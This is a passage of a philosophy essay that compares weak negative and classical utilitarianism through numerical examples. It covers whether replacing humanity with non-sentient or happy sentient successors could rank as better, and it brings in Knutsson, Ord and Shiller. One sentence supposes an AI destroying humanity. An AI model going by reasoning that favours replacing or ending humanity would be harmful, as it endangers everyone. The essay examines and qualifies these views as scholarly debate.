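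A milder version, close to prioritarianism, gives extra weight only to lives that are bad on the whole. Under this version, a change that improves every life always improves the total, and Tännsjö's patient keeps a positive total if the rest of her life was neutral or good. Nielsen, in *Defending Deontic Constraints and Prioritarianism*, likewise finds Tännsjö's reasoning from +100 to a negative result inadequate.

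| Where the extra weight goes | Is Ord's trade allowed at k = 3? | k* for the 95 good and five bad lives |
|---|---|---|
| On moments, measured by well-being | No, though everyone gains | 3.3 |
| On moments, measured by intensity | No, and nobody gains | 3.3 |
| On moments, with no value for individuals | No, and nobody gains or loses | 3.3 |
| On bad lives, which others' happiness can't offset | Yes | None: replacement is always better |
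| On bad lives, at a finite rate | Yes | 19 |

The last option doesn't completely avoid Ord's objection, because people don't know in advance which life they will have. Suppose each of the 100 people has a 95% chance of a life at +60 and a 5% chance of one at −60. The prospect is worth +54 to each of them, so they all have reason to accept it. But at a rate of 20, a weak negative utilitarian who weights whole lives values the expected result at −3 per person and would rather none of them lived. A prospect that is good for each person can therefore still be bad overall, but only at rates above 19, rather than above 4.

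Concern for the worst-off may explain the extra weight better than a special concern with suffering does. Ord tests this by asking whether you would rather spare a very fortunate person some minor suffering or give some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. Anyone who chooses the second is at least partly moved by how badly off a person is. Vinding thinks readers will assume that the happiness also relieves the wretched person's suffering. He asks instead whether we should prevent extreme suffering in a fortunate person or give wretched people isolated pleasures that relieve no suffering, and he expects most people to choose the first. Both tests may capture ordinary intuitions. If so, people give some extra weight to bad lives and some to severe pain, and their break-even rate for the 100 lives lies between 3.3 and 19.

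### Killing everyone for slightly happier successors

Classical utilitarians accept any trade that raises total well-being, including some that are even harder to defend. Knutsson describes two, Suboptimal Earth and Suboptimal Paradise. In the first, someone can kill everyone on Earth and replace them with new sentient beings, such as modified animals or conscious machines, whose total well-being would be slightly greater. In the second, the world is already a paradise without suffering, and the replacements would be happier still. Classical utilitarianism implies that the killing would be right in both cases if there is no better option.

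A classical utilitarian should prefer a painless replacement of humanity by sentient successors even if it increases suffering, as long as it increases happiness by more. Suppose humanity's future would contain 80 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, for a total of 60, and the successors' future would contain 90 and 29, for a total of 61. A weak negative utilitarian who gives suffering six times the weight of happiness values humanity's future at −40 and the successors' at −84, and so opposes the replacement.

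Knutsson concludes that stories about killing everyone give no reason to prefer classical to negative utilitarianism. Johan Gustafsson, who rejects negative utilitarianism, accepts a similar point. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's “Against Negative Utilitarianism”*, he thinks many familiar objections to negative utilitarianism have little force when comparing the two theories, because each has a counterpart against classical utilitarianism.

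Knutsson goes further and finds the implications of classical utilitarianism more objectionable. Killing seems easiest to justify when it prevents something worse, as when someone ends an injured animal's suffering or a police officer shoots an attacker. Killing to create extra happiness can't be justified this way. But these comparisons give little support to a weak negative utilitarian who would end lives that are good for the people living them. The injured animal is better off dead and the attacker threatens others, but neither need be true of a person with 8 units of happiness and 2 of suffering.

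The comparison also depends on who the successors are. Non-sentient successors feel nothing, so they can't be even slightly happier than the people they replace. Knutsson is right that classical utilitarianism permits terrible replacements, but it doesn't permit non-sentient succession when H exceeds S. Weak negative utilitarianism with a rate above k* does not rule it out even then.

The same limit applies to Shiller's argument in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He argues that once we can create artificial beings that live much better lives than ours on fewer resources, we should let humanity die out and use our resources to support them. He starts from the principle that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when this takes comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if it changes who will exist. Most of us already think it wrong to make future people much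 worse off for a small gain to ourselves. Since our choices largely determine who those people will be, Shiller sees no clear line between a duty not to make the future worse and a duty to make it better.

His proposal is much gentler than Knutsson's cases. He rules out force and suicide, and imagines each generation being smaller than the last, with artificial descendants to keep the final humans company. He doesn't claim that anyone is strictly obliged to take part, only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" for our species to do. But he assumes that the successors can be conscious, fall in love, feel joy and live well. If they felt nothing, there would be no better lives to make room for, and his argument would favour keeping humans whose lives are good.

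Group prioritarianism is meant to rule out replacing humanity entirely, even with happy successors. It treats humans and artificial beings as separate groups, and each extra unit of well-being counts for less the more its group already has. Suppose that the successors turn resources into well-being 1,000 times as efficiently as humans, and that a group's contribution is the square root of its total well-being. The best division then gives humans about 0.1% of all resources. If the contribution is the logarithm of the total instead, humans get half.

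Treating humans as a group adds nothing to the classical utilitarian case against non-sentient successors. Machines that feel nothing have no well-being to increase, so under classical utilitarianism all the resources should already go to humans if their lives are good. But if a weak negative utilitarian gives suffering extra weight before adding up humanity's well-being and gets a negative total, treating humans as a group doesn't make that total positive, and she still prefers the machines.

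### From the better outcome to the right act

Ranking replacement above continuation doesn't show that anyone should bring it about. That conclusion also requires the premise that we ought always to choose the act with the best results. Utilitarians accept this premise, but many people who give suffering extra weight don't. Mogensen notes that a theory of which populations are better doesn't by itself determine what we should do, and that the philosophers Samuel Scheffler and Johann Frick have defended reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on such a theory.

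According to Knutsson's reply to Ord, James Griffin's Weak Negative Doctrine holds that we have duties both to promote happiness and to eliminate suffering, and that the duty to promote happiness is weaker. Someone who combines this doctrine with a duty not to kill may think that the world would be better after a painless replacement of humanity and still think it wrong to cause one. The duty not to kill rules out a sudden end or a violent takeover, but not a voluntary phase-out, in which nobody kills anyone. A duty to respect people's choices about having children would also rule out a forced phase-out.

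Such a person is no longer a utilitarian, but she still ranks outcomes the same way. If machines replaced humanity without anyone choosing it, she would consider that better than humanity continuing whenever her rate exceeded k*.

A strict utilitarian can appeal only to consequences. Knutsson lists several that count against killing everyone, however much weight she gives to suffering. People with unusual values usually achieve more by cooperating with others than by fighting them. If similar agents elsewhere in the universe face similar choices, her decision to override everyone else's wishes is evidence that those agents will override hers. And an AI that destroyed humanity might later create vast numbers of sentient beings, who could suffer.

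Some utilitarians add that people do more good if they develop a firm disposition never to kill than if they calculate each time. Knutsson replies that even if a good disposition would stop someone from killing everyone, the act could still have had the best results, and utilitarians would then have to call it right. He also thinks some utilitarians would want people to calculate when the stakes are this high.

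### Options better than either

Other options can beat replacement with non-sentient successors even when k exceeds k*, as the earlier example of halving humanity's suffering showed. People could also create sentient successors who live well. The table again uses a future in which humanity has 80 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, and the transition to non-sentient successors causes 4 units of suffering, so k* is 5. The sentient successors have 90 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, and the transition to them also causes 4 units of suffering.

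| Option | Value at k = 6 | Value at k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity continues unchanged | −40 | −320 |
| Non-sentient successors | −24 | −80 |
| Humanity continues, suffering falls to 15 | −10 | −220 |
| Humanity continues, suffering falls to 5 | +50 | −20 |
| Happy sentient successors | +36 | −90 |

At a rate of 6, all three alternatives beat non-sentient replacement. At a rate of 20, only the largest reduction in suffering does. If S′ is the suffering that remains after reform, continuing is worth H − kS′ and replacement is worth −kT, so reform is better when S′ is less than H/k + T. In this example, the limit is 17.3 units at a rate of 6, so a cut of about 14% would be enough. At a rate of 20, the limit is 8 units, which corresponds to a cut of 60%. As k grows, the limit approaches T, the suffering that the transition would cause.

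Trying reform can be better than non-sentient replacement even if reform might fail. Suppose it either reduces suffering to 5 units or changes nothing. Trying it is then better if the chance of success is above about 18% at a rate of 6, or above 80% at a rate of 20.

If the transition is the same, sentient successors are better than non-sentient ones when their own ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than k. Here the ratio is 18, which is enough if k is 6 but not if k is 20. The chance that they would feel nothing is no reason to choose non-sentient successors, since the result would be the same. The chance that they would suffer matters more. If they might instead have 5 units of happiness and 90 of suffering, then with k at 6, trying to create them is worthwhile only if the chance of this is below about 10%.

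Shiller thinks it will probably be easier to build good lives from scratch than to free humans of disease, cruelty and unhappiness, because our bodies and minds didn't evolve to be easy to repair. A weak negative utilitarian who agrees might expect successors to do more good than reform, but she doesn't have to choose between them, since people could relieve much of their own suffering and also create some happy artificial minds without humanity dying out.

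Above k*, non-sentient replacement is the best option only if the alternatives all fail. Suffering would have to be too deeply rooted for people to reduce it enough, or people would have to be unwilling to try. Sentient successors would also have to be impossible, too likely to suffer, or not happy enough to outweigh their suffering at her exchange rate. This could happen if that rate is very high, or if machines already control the world and people can no longer improve their lives or decide what comes after them.
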